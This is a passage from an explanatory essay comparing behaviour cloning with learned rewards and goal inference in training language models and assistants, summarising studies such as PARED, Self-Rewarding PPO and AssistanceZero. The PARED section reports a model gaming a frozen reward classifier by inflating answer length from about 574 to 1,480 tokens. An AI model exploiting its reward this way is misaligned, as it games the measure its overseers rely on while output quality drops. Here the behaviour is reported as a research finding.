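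In the second experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters started from an SFT checkpoint and learned from recorded dialogues. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60 after two rounds. SPIN, which also favours demonstrations over the model's own answers but has no separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second. This comparison is more informative than the one with SFT because both methods train the model on new answers it generates. It suggests that a separate reward model made training more stable, at least in this case.

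Zeng and colleagues also tested the reward model on pairs of answers that people had already ranked. Its average accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 55.9% for the model it started from. But on pairs that tested safety, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The reward was learned from helpful conversations and apparently captured little about what to refuse.

### A reward made from the clone itself

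Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, use a reward that can't contain any goal the clone hasn't learned, because they compute it from the clone. It is

reward = log [p_clone(y | x) / p_base(y | x)]

where p_base is the model before SFT. An answer that SFT made four times as likely gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. An answer that was common both before and after gets zero.

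Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction SFT had already moved it. If a penalty of weight λ keeps the model close to the clone, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_clone × (p_clone / p_base)^(1/λ)

Suppose SFT raises the probability of one answer from 0.005 to 0.02 and leaves another at 0.3. With λ = 0.5, their weights become 0.02 × 4² = 0.32 and 0.3 × 1² = 0.3, so the first answer is slightly more likely than the second. Like a low temperature, this weighting exaggerates what the clone has learned, but it favours answers that the demonstrations made more likely rather than those that were already most likely.

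The researchers trained Mistral-7B on about 326,000 demonstrations and then practised on prompts from another dataset. They averaged scores from tests of instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and conversation:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 21.8 |
| SFT, 2 passes through the demonstrations | 30.0 |
| SFT, extended to 6 passes | 24.2 |
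| SPIN after SFT | 28.3 |
| Self-rewarding after SFT | 32.4 |

The extended SFT run is a useful control because more training on the same answers made the model worse, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from the new prompts. In a separate test with Llama 3, training after SFT with a reward model based on human preferences raised one measure of instruction following from 28.4% to 31.1%, while training with the self-made reward raised it to 41.5%. Practice on new prompts therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. But the self-made reward lowered the model's score on science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, from 25.7% to 18.3%.

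The reward comes entirely from the clone and its starting model, so these gains are evidence that a reward step can help without adding information about the goal.

### PARED's short list of features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, propose PARED, a method whose reward depends on only eight features of an answer. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a larger language model, five describe the answer's topic, and one is its length. A simple classifier learns to use these features to distinguish demonstrations from answers by the model being trained. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. The researchers retrain the classifier as the model changes.

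Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 main demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Another AI system compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model on 400 prompts per audience. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won, leaving out ties:

| Training | Qwen, 3B | Gemma, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
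| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then direct use of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |

For Qwen, cloning did better than PARED alone, and using both did better still. SFT followed by DPO, which learns from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward, had a win rate of 82.0%, so using an explicit reward gave only a small advantage over it.

The last row tests whether the gain came from the demonstrations or from the larger model that supplied the scores. For Qwen, using the scores directly made the clone worse, so what PARED learned from the demonstrations seems to have mattered. For Gemma, the scores worked better without PARED, so the reward learned from demonstrations can't explain that improvement and may even have reduced the benefit of the scores.

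PARED also did well with only 500 demonstrations. Qwen's win rate was 57.9% after SFT and 64.6% after PARED alone. But SFT went through the demonstrations once, while PARED made 1,250 updates using newly written answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of much more training.

One experiment shows that an inferred reward can depend on a nuisance variable, in this case answer length. When the researchers trained the classifier once and then froze it, it gave higher scores to longer answers. The SFT model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier then rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations. The model's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone. Retraining the classifier kept answers at about 650 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate.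 When length was removed from the features, the win rate was 83.7% even with a frozen classifier.

Closer imitation doesn't explain the gain after SFT. The measured distance between Qwen's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during PARED training, yet the judge preferred the resulting answers. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may partly have rewarded style or length. They used only one judge, and their error margins don't cover differences between training runs.

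### Why a reward can help without new information

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why learning a reward model first should help. A reward model learned from a dataset can't contain more information about people's wishes than the dataset does, and new answers generated by the policy add none. The researchers prove that if the possible reward models correspond exactly to the possible policies, and training finds the best of each, learning a reward model first leads to the same policy as learning the policy directly.

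In practice, the two-stage procedure worked better. The researchers compared the two procedures on summarization, mostly using people's preferences between pairs of summaries rather than demonstrations. Both used the same data, starting model and optimizer. One learned a policy directly from the human comparisons. The other learned a reward model from them, had the policy write 25 summaries for each post, and trained the policy on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This two-stage procedure did better even when both made the same number of updates.

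They then tested several explanations. If the new summaries made optimization easier, adding many more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the result. If reward models did better because they could learn from more varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the data came from a single model, but the reward step still improved the policy. Reward models also judged unfamiliar summaries better than policies did, but they were already better on familiar ones, and this explanation doesn't account for that.

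The researchers favour the explanation that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. A reward model then has an easier rule to learn, and the second stage is limited to policies that are good according to some simple rule. In their maze example, checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without going through walls, while finding one requires knowing which direction to take at every square.

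The error formula from Foster and colleagues shows how much this could matter. With 1,000 traces and a million candidate policies, the clone's shortfall was guaranteed to be at most 14% of the total reward. If only 1,000 of those policies are best for some simple goal, and the clerk's is one of them, the limit falls to about 8.5% with the same traces. It falls because assuming that the clerk is pursuing a simple goal rules out the other 999,000 policies. If he isn't pursuing one, the assumption may rule out his policy too.

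Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing summaries, which is evidence that checking summaries is simpler than writing them. They claim only that this explanation had the least evidence against it. The explanation also partly fits invoices, because "the money went to the supplier's own account" is a shorter rule than the 40 steps that get it there. But a reward model can check that rule only if it can find out who owns the account.

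### An assistant that has to discover the goal

In all of the language-model experiments, the model learned one general way of answering and then applied it. An assistant can also infer a particular person's goal while working with her. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared this with copying in a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant had to help a person build a house from a plan, and it could see what she built but not the plan. Each correct action earned one point and each wrong one lost a point. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, too many to consider one by one.

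To train a clone, the researchers simulated people building 10,000 houses and removed the plans from the recordings. They trained a network to predict the builder's next action. After trying 540 combinations of training settings, they fine-tuned it on recordings of a skilled human assistant. The other assistant, AssistanceZero, learned to predict which block belonged in each position and what the person would do next. It then searched possible sequences of actions for the ones likely to help most.

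With a simulated person, the clone built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26.0%. The simulated person needed about 245 building actions alone, 241 with the clone and 179 with AssistanceZero. In a study with real people, participants rated the clone's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

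The two assistants had very unequal training resources. AssistanceZero trained in a simulator with a model of human behaviour, where it was given the correct plan and received points for each block. The clone learned from recordings, and the researchers had recorded a human assistant in only nine sessions. Most of the gap could therefore come from AssistanceZero's practice with known answers.

Two other results make that less likely. The researchers trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in the same simulator and with the same kind of reward. These assistants didn't separately predict the plan and then search for helpful actions. The best of them built 7.2% of the house, even with some extra guidance towards placing the right blocks, compared with 27.0% for AssistanceZero under the same conditions, so practice with known answers wasn't enough by itself. AssistanceZero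 also did just as well when it acted without searching, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game. These results suggest that predicting the goal helps, but PPO differs from AssistanceZero in other ways, and neither result shows how a clone would do with hundreds of recorded sessions.

The same paper contains a second comparison. To build their simulated people, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five participants and tried several ways of imitating them. This time every simulated builder could see the plan:

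| Simulated builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1.89 | 71% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 91% |
| Planner trained without recordings | 6.85 | 100% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

The clone predicted people's next actions best but was slower than they were at building a house, probably because its small errors compounded. Adding a planner that was given the goal made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real people. The planner alone was faster than people but did not act much like them. None of the systems had to infer the goal, so the comparison shows how much having the right goal helps but doesn't test how reliably a system can find it.

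### What a fair comparison would require

Cloning has worked well when demonstrations are plentiful and the system is then used in similar conditions. Examples are the standard control benchmarks, where plain cloning nearly matched its demonstrators, and Qwen with 4,000 example answers. In those cases, adding a learned reward after cloning often helped, but replacing cloning with a learned reward did not always help. Goal inference helps most clearly when people want different things and show what they want as they work. The Minecraft clone had learned how a good assistant usually acts, but the right help depended on which house the person was building.

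None of the machine experiments covers the case where goal inference is most attractive, when conditions change after a person demonstrates a task. The kitchen robot experiment came closest, but it had no clone for comparison. The language-model studies used new prompts but kept the task the same. They also didn't test the conditions in which the choice of assumptions matters most, when demonstrators all make the same mistake or act on something the model can't see.

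The manager could run such a test with her 1,000 traces and a practice copy of the accounts program. Both systems should start from the same model and get the same amount of practice and computing. The cloned system could use its practice to reweight its traces, as ALICE does. The other system would infer a reward and practise earning it. She could then change the share of forged invoices or add software that verifies account owners, and measure how much money reaches the right accounts.

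A third system should practise with her own scores instead of the inferred reward. If it did much better than the second system, the inferred goal would probably be the problem. If the two did equally badly, she should check the planning and the information on the screen.
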